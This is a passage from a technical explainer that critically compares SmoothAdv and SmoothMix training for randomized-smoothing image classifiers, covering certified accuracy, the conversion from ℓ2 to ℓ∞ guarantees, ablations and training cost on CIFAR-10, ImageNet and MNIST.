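| 1.00 | Noise augmentation | 47 | 30 | 24 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 44 | 13 | 43 |

On these figures, SmoothAdv did not correctly classify most of the images on which the noise-augmented classifier abstained. At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, the SmoothAdv models returned a wrong label on about twice as many images as the noise-augmented models did. CERTIFY also attaches a radius to wrong labels, because the theorem guarantees that the label will not change within that radius, not that it is correct.

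Certified accuracy treats an abstention and a wrong label alike, so the headline comparison doesn't show this drawback. It matters wherever a person can review the image when the classifier abstains. However, these SmoothAdv models are the best at radii of 0.75, 1.0 and 2.0, so most of them had a large ε. Models with a small ε keep a higher clean accuracy and may well make fewer confident mistakes, but Salman and colleagues give abstention rates only for the best models at each radius.

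### Extra data

Salman and colleagues also tested two ways of using extra training data for CIFAR-10, both adapted from work on empirical defences. In the first, pre-training, they used SmoothAdv to train 16 smoothed classifiers, one for each pairing of σ and ε, on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They then replaced each classifier's 1,000-class output layer with a ten-class one and trained all the weights on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at a low learning rate.

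The second method, self-training, uses 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and others collected. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 predicts a label for each image. SmoothAdv training then draws each batch at random from either CIFAR-10 or the newly labelled images, and multiplies the loss on predicted labels by 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

| Training data | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
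| CIFAR-10 only | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| With pre-training | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| With self-training | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 29 | 19 |
| With both | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

Either method adds seven points at radius 0.25 and about four at 0.5 and 0.75. From radius 1.0 on, the gains are two points or less. Using both is hardly better than using one, and at radius 1.0 it is a point worse than using no extra data. Salman and colleagues report a total improvement over noise augmentation of up to 22 points, but the largest gap in their table is 20.

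The flat results at large radii may understate how much extra data helps. Self-training used one noise sample per image, while the best CIFAR-10-only models at large radii came from a grid of up to eight samples. Among the listed CIFAR-10-only models with one sample, the best reaches about 36% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 40% with self-training. Extra data still clearly helps most when σ is low, because heavier noise hides the detail that distinguishes similar classes and more examples cannot restore it.

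Pre-training needs a large labelled dataset with images similar enough to be useful. Self-training needs unlabelled images that mostly belong to the ten classes, and a first network accurate enough to label them. A bad choice of data or first network would lower certified accuracy, but the certificates would still be valid.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Much of the literature on adversarial examples limits the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, rather than its ℓ2 norm, which is its overall length. If each of d pixel values changes by at most t, the ℓ2 norm is at most t√d. A classifier with a certified ℓ2 radius r is therefore also robust to every perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm below r/√d.

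For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4. An ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, two steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. At that radius Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. They compared this with earlier certified defences for ℓ∞:

| Method | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 68.2 | 86.2 |
| Carmon and others | 63.8 | 80.7 |
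| Wong and Kolter, ensemble | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| Wong and Kolter, single network | 53.9 | 68.3 |
| Interval bound propagation | 50.0 | 70.2 |

The comparison mixes different kinds of guarantee and different amounts of data. The last three methods bound the network's output directly, so their certificates are certain. The first two rely on random sampling, so each of their certificates holds with high probability. Salman and colleagues picked the best SmoothAdv model at radius 0.435 from all those they trained. Their best results without extra data were 73% at radius 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, so the model in the table, with 68.2% at 0.435, was almost certainly trained on additional images.

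The converted guarantee also weakens quickly as the limit grows. At 8/255, a common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. SmoothAdv's certified accuracy at radius 1.75 is about 24%, so that accuracy is guaranteed at this limit. The factor √d is exact, because a perturbation that changes every pixel by t has length t√d. But the ℓ2 ball of that radius also contains many perturbations that change a few pixels by far more than t, and the classifier has to withstand those too.

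On ImageNet, √d is 388, so certifying even an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52. Salman and colleagues report certified accuracies of 38.2% for SmoothAdv and 28.6% for noise augmentation, with clean accuracies of 54.6% and 57.2% respectively. They describe the lead as about 8.2 points, but their figures differ by 9.6. They measured at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, slightly less than required, so certified accuracy at 1/255 may be a little lower for both methods.

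## How does SmoothMix use mixup, and what does it add?

Like SmoothAdv, SmoothMix (Jeong et al.) attacks the soft smoothed classifier, but it has no fixed attack radius ε, so the attack can travel several times farther. The network then trains on points between the original image and the attack's endpoint.

The second half of that recipe comes from mixup, which Zhang and others introduced in 2018 as a way to make extra training data. Mixup takes two training images and a random number λ between 0 and 1, blends the images pixel by pixel in the proportions 1 − λ and λ, and blends their labels in the same proportions. With λ = 0.3, for example, a blend might be 70% cat image and 30% dog image, and the network is trained to predict 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. This training makes predictions change gradually between the training images.

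SmoothMix blends each image with an adversarial example made from that same image, a method Jeong and colleagues call self-mixup. The adversarial example's share of the label goes to the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K.

### Over-confident neighbours

The reason for doing this starts from the certificate. Inside the certified radius the label cannot change, so if two points have different labels, the balls around them cannot overlap. For an image x with label A and a nearby point x̃ with label B, this means

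$$R(x)+R(\tilde x)\;\le\;\|x-\tilde x\|_2.$$

If σ = 0.5, x̃ is at a distance of 2.0 from x, and B gets 99% of the noisy votes at x̃, then the certified radius at x̃ is 1.16. The radius at x therefore cannot exceed 0.84, however well the base classifier does on noisy copies of x. If B got only 60% of the votes at x̃, the limit at x would be 1.87. The more confident the classifier is in the wrong label at x̃, the lower the limit on the radius at x. Jeong and colleagues call a neighbour like x̃ over-confident when it contains little that would justify its label, and they want to lower the classifier's confidence there.

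As evidence they attacked CIFAR-10 test images with PGD on a ResNet-110 smoothed at σ = 0.5, and let the attack radius grow. They recorded the mean share of noisy votes for the true class and the mean share for the strongest other class, in percent:

| Attack radius ε | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 66.4 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Strongest other class | 24.2 | 37.8 | 59.5 | 71.8 | 78.5 | 82.0 |

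At ε = 5.0 the classifier is more confident in a wrong class (82.0%) than it was in the right one on clean images (66.4%). Jeong and colleagues regard this as abnormal, but it is not obviously so, because any classifier grows confident once the image is well past the decision boundary. If x were 0.5 from the boundary of a two-class linear classifier, moving it 2.0 toward the boundary would give the wrong class 99.9% of the votes. The measured mean at that distance was 59.5%. Whether the confidence is excessive depends on what the attacked images look like, and Jeong and colleagues show two of them. In one, the attack turned the image into something resembling another class, so high confidence in that class seems fair. In the other, it merely removed features of the original class. The confidence is excessive for images of the second kind, but nobody counted how common they are.

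The limit on x is also loose at these averages. At a distance of 2.0, a vote of 59.5% gives x̃ a radius of 0.12 and leaves 1.88 for x. At 3.0, a vote of 71.8% leaves 2.71. CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 1.9 at this σ, and the average certified radius of a noise-augmented classifier is about 0.5. So the neighbours can only limit the radius of images whose attacked versions are much more confidently wrong than the mean. There are probably many such images, since averages hide the spread, but the table doesn't give their number. Jeong and colleagues are fairly careful about this, writing in their one-sentence summary that over-confident inputs near the data "may cause adversarial vulnerability".

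### One SmoothMix update

For each training image x with label y, the algorithm of Jeong and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors and one mixing ratio λ, the latter uniformly from the interval [0, ½].
2. Starting from x, take T steps of length α in the direction that raises the plug-in SmoothAdv loss. Don't project back into a ball. Call the end point x̃.
3. Blend x with x̃ to get a mixed input, and blend the smoothed prediction at x with the uniform distribution to get its label.
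4. Add the m noise vectors to x and to the mixed input, compute a loss on each set, and update the weights.

(The step size α has nothing to do with the failure probability of CERTIFY, which has the same letter.) In symbols, step 3 is

$$x^{\text{mix}}=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,\tilde x,\qquad y^{\text{mix}}=(1-\lambda)\,G(x)+\lambda\,\tfrac{1}{K},$$

where G(x) is the soft smoothed classifier's vector of class probabilities, estimated from the m noisy copies. The total loss is

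$$L=L_{\text{nat}}+\kappa\,L_{\text{mix}}.$$

L_nat is the noise-augmentation loss on x with its true label, and L_mix is the cross-entropy between the blended label and the network's output on noisy copies of the mixed input. We write the weight as κ, where Jeong and colleagues use η, because η already denotes the noise here.

Suppose there are ten classes, the sampled λ is 0.4, and the smoothed classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.7. The true class then gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46 in the blended label. If one other class has the remaining 0.3, it gets 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22, and each of the other eight classes gets 0.04.

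The blended label is less confident than the prediction at x, but the true class still has the highest probability. This always holds when the true class has the highest probability at x, because the uniform part adds the same amount to every class and the rest only shrinks the gaps between them. The certificate depends on how often the base classifier predicts each class under noise, not on how confident each prediction is. A base classifier that reproduced the blended label on every noisy copy of the mixed input would give the true class a probability of only 0.46 each time, but every copy would still count as a vote for it. Training toward lower confidence can therefore lead to larger certified radii.

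The effect on a single noisy copy depends on whether the network's output is above or below the target. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the output minus the target. Suppose the target is 0.46 for the true class and 0.22 for the rival. If the network gives them 0.2 and 0.7 on some noisy copy of the mixed input, the differences are −0.26 and +0.48, so the update raises the true class's logit and lowers the rival's. If the network gives the true class 0.95, the update lowers its logit, whereas SmoothAdv would push the probability further toward 1.

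SmoothMix builds the blended label from G(x) instead of y, so the mixup loss can also reinforce the smoothed classifier's mistakes. If G(x) is 0.3 for the true class and 0.6 for a rival, the blended label at λ = 0.4 is 0.22 for the true class and 0.40 for the rival, and the mixup loss trains the classifier to favor the rival at the blended image too. Only L_nat trains toward the true label, and only at x itself, whereas SmoothAdv trains the attacked version of such an image on its true label. SmoothMix may therefore lose less clean accuracy on hard images, but this is an inference from the formulas that Jeong and colleagues do not test.

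### The one-step adversary

Before mixing, SmoothMix can optionally replace x with the point the attack reached after its first step, keeping the true label y. Both the ordinary loss and the mixup loss then use this point in place of x. The attack has already computed the smoothed prediction at this point.

With this switch on, L_nat is SmoothAdv training with a single attack step and an attack radius of α. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, α is 1.0, equal to the ε of the SmoothAdv model that Jeong and colleagues use for comparison. The version called "SmoothMix + one-step adversary", which produces most of the best results, therefore combines single-step SmoothAdv with the mixup loss.

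### How far out the training points lie

Every step has the same length, so x̃ can be at most αT away from x. The settings were:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet | ResNet-110 | ResNet-50 |
| Noise samples m | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Steps T at σ = 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 2, 4, 8 | 4, 4, 4 | –, 1, 1 |
| Step size α at σ = 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 2 | –, 8, 8 |
| Longest reach αT | 8σ | 8σ | 8 |

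On CIFAR-10 the weight κ was 5. On MNIST, Jeong and colleagues report both 1 and 5.

At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, x̃ can be up to 4.0 from the image, twice the largest ε that Salman and colleagues tried, but the network never trains on x̃ itself. Since λ averages ¼ and never exceeds ½, the mixed input lies about 1.0 from x on average if the attack runs in a straight line, and 2.0 at most. A typical mixed input is therefore no farther from x than an attacked image in SmoothAdv with ε = 1.0. Unlike SmoothAdv's attacked images, the mixed inputs are spread along the segment between x and x̃, and their labels soften with distance from x.

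The farthest mixed input is 4σ away, close to the largest radius that CERTIFY can return, 3.8σ, so the mixed inputs cover roughly the range of distances that can be certified. Jeong and colleagues don't mention how close the two values are, but they say that they scale αT with σ because the certifiable radius has a ceiling that grows with σ.

### Why λ stops at one half, and why there is no ball

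Ordinary mixup draws λ from the whole interval [0, 1]. Jeong and colleagues stop at ½ because the attack sometimes produces an image that does look like another class, as in the first of their two examples. At λ = 1 the network would have to learn that such an image belongs to no class in particular, which is bad training data. Staying in the half nearer to x mostly avoids this while still flattening the confidence that builds up between x and the attacked image. The argument is sensible, but it rests on looking at examples. They report no run that draws λ from [0, 1] or stops at ¼, so no experiment supports the choice of ½ specifically.

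SmoothAdv labels the attacked image with the true class, which may be wrong far from x, so ε has to stay small. SmoothMix assigns no class to its attacked image x̃, so it does little harm if x̃ drifts into another class. It therefore does not project x̃ into a ball. Gradients of robust classifiers also tend to line up with what people see in images, so Jeong and colleagues expect a long attack on a smoothed classifier to end in a meaningfully different image, whereas an equally long attack on an ordinary network would mostly produce noise.

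SmoothMix's adversarial search is bounded, although Jeong and colleagues call it "unrestricted". Their original objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared distance from x. They drop the penalty in practice, correctly reasoning that a finite αT has the same effect, since T steps of length α cannot go farther than αT from x. On ImageNet, they also project the one-step adversary into a ball of radius 1.0 before it replaces the clean image, because a single step of length 8 would put it much too far from x.

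SmoothMix doesn't confine its adversarial examples to a ball of fixed radius, on the idea that robustness should vary from image to image. Jeong and colleagues prove that the alternative of giving each image its own noise level σ fails in high dimensions. If the noise level is σ at x and a different value τ at x′, a worst-case base classifier that gives label A with probability p at x can give it a probability of at most C/d at x′, however close x′ is to x. Here d is the number of pixel values, and C does not depend on d.

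A CIFAR-10 example shows the geometry behind the proof. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35, and noise with τ = 0.55 has a length of about 30.5. The two noises lie on thin shells that barely overlap, and a classifier can be right on one shell and wrong on the other. The noise level therefore has to be almost constant across the region being certified, and Jeong and colleagues turned to the training loss rather than varying the noise level.

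### Results against noise augmentation and SmoothAdv

Jeong and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the usual CERTIFY settings. For SmoothAdv, they used models released by Salman and colleagues, with T = 10, m = 8 and ε = 1.0. Certified accuracies are in percent.

| σ | Training | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise augmentation | 0.424 | 76.6 | 42.2 | 25.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
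| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 73.4 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 0.553 | 77.1 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | + one-step adversary | 0.548 | 74.2 | 57.4 | 47.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Noise augmentation | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | SmoothMix | 0.715 | 65.0 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 | 0 |
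| 0.50 | + one-step adversary | 0.737 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Noise augmentation | 0.542 | 47.2 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 0.660 | 50.8 | 39.0 | 33.6 | 28.5 | 19.4 | 12.0 |
| 1.00 | SmoothMix | 0.725 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 32.9 | 28.7 | 21.3 | 15.5 |
| 1.00 | + one-step adversary | 0.773 | 45.1 | 37.5 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 23.4 | 17.2 |

At σ = 0.5, SmoothMix with the one-step adversary raises the average certified radius (ACR) by 40% over noise augmentation and by 8% over this SmoothAdv model. The gain over SmoothAdv comes entirely from larger radii. The two methods have the same certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and SmoothMix is six points ahead at 1.5, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower. Without the one-step adversary, SmoothMix matches SmoothAdv's clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy is slightly lower at radii up to 0.75 and higher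 from 1.0 on.

At σ = 0.25, plain SmoothMix has a clean accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 76.6% for noise augmentation, a difference about as large as chance would produce. The one-step adversary lowers the ACR at this noise level.

The ImageNet results are closer still:

| | Noise augmentation, σ = 0.5 | SmoothAdv, σ = 0.5 | SmoothMix, σ = 0.5 | Noise augmentation, σ = 1.0 | SmoothAdv, σ = 1.0 | SmoothMix, σ = 1.0 |
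|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.733 | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.875 | 1.040 | 1.047 |
| r = 0 | 57 | 54 | 55 | 44 | 40 | 40 |
| r = 0.5 | 46 | 49 | 50 | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| r = 1.0 | 37 | 43 | 43 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| r = 1.5 | 29 | 37 | 38 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| r = 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 27 | 26 |
| r = 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 25 | 24 |
| r = 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| r = 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 15 | 17 |

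At σ = 0.5, SmoothMix leads SmoothAdv by at most one point, or five of the 500 test images, less than the standard error of about two points. The certified accuracies imply that radii vary across images with a standard deviation of about 0.85, so the standard error of each ACR is near 0.04, twice the gap between 0.825 and 0.846. Both methods were presumably tested on the same 500 images, which makes the error in the difference smaller, but the published averages aren't enough to calculate how much smaller. SmoothMix has a solid advantage over noise augmentation at large radii, but its advantage over SmoothAdv on ImageNet is not established.

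Jeong and colleagues have released their ImageNet models and code, so certifying 5,000 images instead of 500 could settle this. It would reduce the error in the ACR to about 0.012 and take about 150 GPU-hours at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported.

### What the ablations support

All the ablations use MNIST at σ = 1.0, where noise augmentation has an ACR of 1.620. MNIST is also the only dataset on which Jeong and colleagues repeated their runs. Over five random seeds at this σ, the ACRs of SmoothAdv and SmoothMix had standard deviations of 0.002 or less, so differences of 0.01 are larger than the variation between seeds.

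The weight κ and the one-step adversary trade clean accuracy for large radii. The row for κ = 16 comes from the ablation and the others from the main MNIST comparison:

| Training | ACR | r = 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 1.620 | 96.3 | 79.8 | 32.5 | 10.9 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.779 | 95.8 | 80.8 | 43.3 | 22.2 |
| SmoothMix, κ = 1 | 1.788 | 95.5 | 80.6 | 43.2 | 23.9 |
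| + one-step adversary | 1.816 | 94.7 | 79.4 | 44.8 | 27.4 |
| SmoothMix, κ = 5 | 1.820 | 93.7 | 77.9 | 44.8 | 28.9 |
| + one-step adversary | 1.823 | 93.3 | 77.5 | 44.9 | 29.3 |
| SmoothMix, κ = 16 | 1.812 | 92.9 | 76.6 | 44.5 | 29.6 |

Jeong and colleagues' claim that raising κ consistently improves certified robustness holds at radius 2.5, though the gains there are very small after κ = 4. The ACR peaks around κ = 4 or 5 and then declines, from 1.820 at κ = 4 to 1.817 at 8 and 1.812 at 16, because certified accuracy falls at every radius up to 2.0.

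The SmoothMix paper also suggests that the gains from SmoothMix and SmoothAdv can add to each other. On MNIST they mostly overlap. SmoothAdv gains 0.159 over noise augmentation, SmoothMix with κ = 5 gains 0.200, and adding the one-step adversary to SmoothMix raises its gain to 0.203. Combining the methods helps more on CIFAR-10, where the corresponding gains at σ = 1.0 are 0.118, 0.183 and 0.231.

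The number of noise samples m has a small effect once it is above 1:

| m | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 1.744 | 1.776 | 1.789 | 1.788 |
| Clean accuracy | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.9 |

With m = 1, SmoothMix trains on one noisy copy of the image and one of the mixed input. On MNIST, its ACR is 0.124 higher than that of noise augmentation, so it achieves three quarters of its m = 4 gain without extra noisy copies of the clean image. This result bears on the open question of how much of SmoothAdv's gain over noise augmentation comes from its extra noisy copies.

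On handwritten digits, how the attack divides its path into steps hardly affects certified accuracy. A small network reached similar accuracies with four combinations of step length α and step count T for which αT = 8, from one step of length 8 to eight steps of length 1, with only a slight loss for the single step. Jeong and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples of a smoothed classifier may be easier to find than expected, and that a small T can reduce the computation needed for training. On ImageNet they set T = 1, mainly to save computation. They report no ImageNet run with more steps, so it is unclear whether the result carries over to a ResNet-50 on photographs.

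The ablation of the norm bound deserves a closer look, because it is the evidence for leaving the bound out. Jeong and colleagues added a projection into balls of different radii ε:

| ε | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 1.723 | 1.751 | 1.778 | 1.788 | 1.789 |

The SmoothMix paper concludes that the method works best with no restriction on how far the attack can move. But with αT = 8 the attack cannot leave a ball of radius 8, so the last two columns are the same method run twice. The experiment suggests that a longer reach is better up to 8σ. No run went farther, so it cannot show whether the optimum lies at 8σ or beyond. Even at ε = 2 the ACR is 0.103 higher than with noise augmentation, so SmoothMix keeps most of its gain on MNIST under a fairly tight bound.

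SmoothMix trains on points far out along the adversarial direction and gives those points softened labels. An ablation that kept the mixed inputs but labelled them with plain G(x), without the uniform part, would separate the effects of these two changes, but it is missing. If that run performed as well as SmoothMix, the benefit would come from training at many distances and have little to do with calibrating over-confident neighbours.

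Jeong and colleagues measured calibration by moving from a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image toward its adversarial example and recording the smallest mixing ratio at which the label changed. They compared a noise-augmented model with a SmoothMix model at σ = 0.25, using 50 PGD steps and a loose bound of ε = 8, and report that SmoothMix improved the balance between the two ends. This confirms that the loss moves the decision boundary as intended. But any training method that increases the certified radius should also move the boundary farther from the image, so the result doesn't isolate the role of the labels.

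### How much of the lead over SmoothAdv is due to the baseline

Jeong and colleagues compared SmoothMix with SmoothAdv, using ε = 1.0 for SmoothAdv at every noise level. The best ε for SmoothAdv is usually between 2σ and 4σ, so 1.0 suits σ = 0.25, is at the low end for σ = 0.5, and is too small for σ = 1.0. SmoothMix, by contrast, searches farther for adversarial examples as σ grows. On CIFAR-10 with the one-step adversary, its lead in ACR grows from 0.004 at σ = 0.25 to 0.053 at σ = 0.5 and 0.113 at σ = 1.0, as SmoothAdv's ε becomes less suitable. The lead also grows with σ on MNIST, where ε is again fixed at 1.0.

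Salman and colleagues list individual models with a larger ε, which allows a rough comparison with SmoothMix. At σ = 0.5, their PGD model with ε = 2.0, T = 2 and m = 8 certifies 38% at radius 1.0 and 28% at 1.5, slightly more than SmoothMix's 37.2% and 25.7%, but its clean accuracy is 57%, against SmoothMix's 61.8%. The area under the certified-accuracy curve up to radius 1.75 approximates the ACR. It is about 0.67 for the ε = 1.0 baseline, 0.69 for the ε = 2.0 model and 0.71 for SmoothMix with the one-step adversary, so choosing a better ε closes about half of the gap between the baseline and SmoothMix.

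At σ = 1.0, two models from the tables of Salman and colleagues have higher certified accuracy than SmoothMix at large radii. One, listed as a DDN run, reaches 18% at radius 2.0, compared with 17.2% for SmoothMix, but its clean accuracy is only 39%, compared with 45.1%. The other, a PGD run with ε = 2.0, T = 10 and m = 2, is stronger evidence against SmoothMix because its clean accuracy is about the same, at 45%. It reaches 17% certified accuracy at radius 2.25, compared with 14.7% for SmoothMix.

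The upper envelopes show SmoothAdv level or ahead everywhere:

| Dataset | Training | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv, best of 640 settings | 58 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothMix, best of six models | 57.9 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 17.2 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv, best of 24 settings | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| ImageNet | SmoothMix, best of two models | 50 | 43 | 38 | 26 |

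This comparison is unfair in the other direction, since picking the best of 640 models on the test set flatters SmoothAdv, and SmoothMix had no ImageNet model at σ = 0.25, the level that does best at radius 0.5. Taking both comparisons together, SmoothMix does not seem to reach certified accuracies that SmoothAdv cannot reach at a given radius. It offers something more modest and probably more useful, a single setting per noise level that does well across radii and keeps more clean accuracy than a SmoothAdv model tuned for large ones. (Jeong and colleagues say that the two methods have equally many hyperparameters, with α replacing ε. That leaves out κ.)

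All the CIFAR-10 figures for SmoothMix are from single runs. With 10,000 test images, sampling error in the ACR at σ = 0.5 is only about 0.008, too small to explain the lead of 0.053 over the released SmoothAdv model. It is unknown how much the ACR on CIFAR-10 would change with another random seed. The small deviations on MNIST are some reassurance, but MNIST is a much easier problem, and several of Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to chance level, which could not have been predicted from MNIST. The closest rival at σ = 0.5 was Jeong and Shin's consistency regularization rather than SmoothAdv. It uses no attack and has an ACR of 0.720.

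### Mixup in other training methods

Few later methods seem to have adopted the mixup loss for smoothed classifiers. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) uses it in SPACTE, a method that trains a single network with several output heads. Each head has its own classification loss and, in the version built on SmoothMix, its own mixup loss, with weights that vary from image to image. The mixed input and its blended label come from the ensemble of heads, so all heads train toward a common target. The mixup loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), whereas SmoothMix uses cross-entropy. The paper adopts the explanation that over-confident examples need calibrating and does not test it separately. SPACTE can equally well use the consistency loss instead of mixup, so any gain over SmoothMix comes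 from having several heads.

Mixup is far more common in the training of ordinary, unsmoothed networks, and some of those methods look a lot like SmoothMix. Jeong and colleagues discuss the nearest relatives:

- Lamb and others (2019) added a mixup loss between adversarial examples to standard mixup training. The networks were about as robust as with adversarial training and lost less clean accuracy.
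- Lee and others (2020), in a method called Adversarial Vertex Mixup, extended the adversarial perturbation to a few times its length and interpolated the labels along that line. This is the closest to SmoothMix in its geometry.
- Stutz and others (2020) trained networks to give uniform predictions on adversarial examples, without any mixing of images. The aim was to detect adversarial examples from kinds of attack that the network had not met in training.

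None of these methods yields a certificate. Their robustness is empirical, measured against particular attacks, so their accuracies are not comparable with the certified accuracies above. Smoothing also lets training use more distant adversarial examples. Adversarial Vertex Mixup has to extrapolate past the end of a short attack, whereas SmoothMix can run the attack itself to 8σ. Jeong and colleagues regard adversarial training with such distant examples as fundamentally difficult for an unsmoothed network.

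## What does the extra training cost?

SmoothAdv and SmoothMix take longer to train than noise augmentation because they run the network many more times on each image. The simplest way to compare the methods is to count passes, where one pass means running the network forward on one noisy copy of an image and then backpropagating. Noise augmentation makes one pass per image in each epoch, for the weight update. SmoothAdv makes m passes in each of its T attack steps and m more for the weight update, which comes to m(T + 1). SmoothMix also makes mT passes for its attack, but then trains on noisy copies of both the original image and the mixed input, so its total is m(T + 2). Its blended labels and its one-step adversary need no further passes, because the attack has already computed what they use. (The published pseudocode ends the attack with an extra forward pass, which matters only for the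 one-step adversary with T = 1. The count leaves it out.)

### What the published settings require

Burda and colleagues estimate that backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Roughly half of that goes into the gradient for the weights, which an attack doesn't need. An attack pass therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and a training pass about as much as three. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published settings, not measured.

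| Training | Dataset | m | T | Passes per image | In forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | any | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| SmoothAdv, smallest setting | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| SmoothAdv, largest setting | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 10 | 88 | 184 |
| SmoothMix | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| SmoothAdv with PGD | ImageNet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| SmoothAdv with DDN | ImageNet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
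| SmoothMix | ImageNet | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The gap between 88 and 12 passes on CIFAR-10 comes from the choice of m and T. With the same m and T, SmoothMix needs more passes than SmoothAdv, as it does on ImageNet. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, where Jeong and colleagues used m = 4 for both methods, SmoothAdv needs 44 passes and SmoothMix needs 40.

These counts are per epoch. Salman et al. and Jeong et al. both trained for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 90 on ImageNet, so the ratios between SmoothAdv and SmoothMix also hold for whole training runs. Cohen et al. used a different schedule for their original noise-augmented CIFAR-10 models, so the ratio of total computation relative to those models is not exactly 88.

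The 88-pass setting also overstates how much computation SmoothAdv needs. Jeong and Shin recertified the best released SmoothAdv model at each noise level on the full CIFAR-10 test set, and none of these models used m = 8. The table compares them with SmoothMix using the one-step adversary.

| σ | SmoothAdv, best model: passes | ACR | SmoothMix: passes | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44 | 0.544 | 12 | 0.548 |
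| 0.50 | 22 | 0.717 | 12 | 0.737 |
| 1.00 | 22 | 0.785 | 12 | 0.773 |

At σ = 0.5 and 1.0, the 22-pass SmoothAdv models have a higher ACR than the 88-pass model with ε = 1.0, which reaches 0.689 and 0.682. Most of that gain probably comes from their larger attack radius, ε = 2.0, which requires no extra computation but lowers clean accuracy from 64.4% to 53.1% at σ = 0.5. SmoothMix uses a little over half as many passes as these 22-pass models, and its ACR is higher at σ = 0.5 and lower at σ = 1.0.

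### The cost of finding the settings

Salman and colleagues found those SmoothAdv models by trying 640 settings on CIFAR-10. Adding up m(T + 1) over these settings gives 16,800 passes per image per epoch, an average of 26 per model. At the speed Jeong and Shin measured for SmoothAdv, training all 640 models would take about 17,600 hours, or two years, on one graphics card.

The search may also have to be repeated for each new network. Jeong and Shin tried the settings that worked best on ResNet-110 at σ = 0.5 on two other architectures, and both had a lower ACR than with the default setting of ε = 1.0. The ACR was 0.682 instead of 0.692 on ResNet-20, and 0.659 instead of 0.671 on DenseNet-40. These differences are small, so the default is a reasonable choice for anyone who cannot run a search.

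### Measured training times

Salman and colleagues report that training on CIFAR-10 took between a few hours and a few days on one NVIDIA P100 card, depending on T and m. On ImageNet, using four V100 cards, it took from two days (about 190 GPU-hours) for noise augmentation to six days (about 580 GPU-hours) for SmoothAdv. This threefold increase matches the number of passes for the DDN variant. The PGD variant, with two passes, should have taken about four days, but they don't give separate times for the two variants.

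Jeong and Shin provide the most direct comparison. They trained four methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 on one TITAN X (Pascal) card. Of the four, only SmoothAdv uses an attack. Consistency regularization just needs a second noisy copy of each image, while MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, typically uses 16 copies. The numbers in the passes column are again calculated rather than measured.

| Training | Passes per image | Hours | Time relative to noise augmentation | Peak memory (GB) |
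|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 1 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Consistency regularization | 2 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
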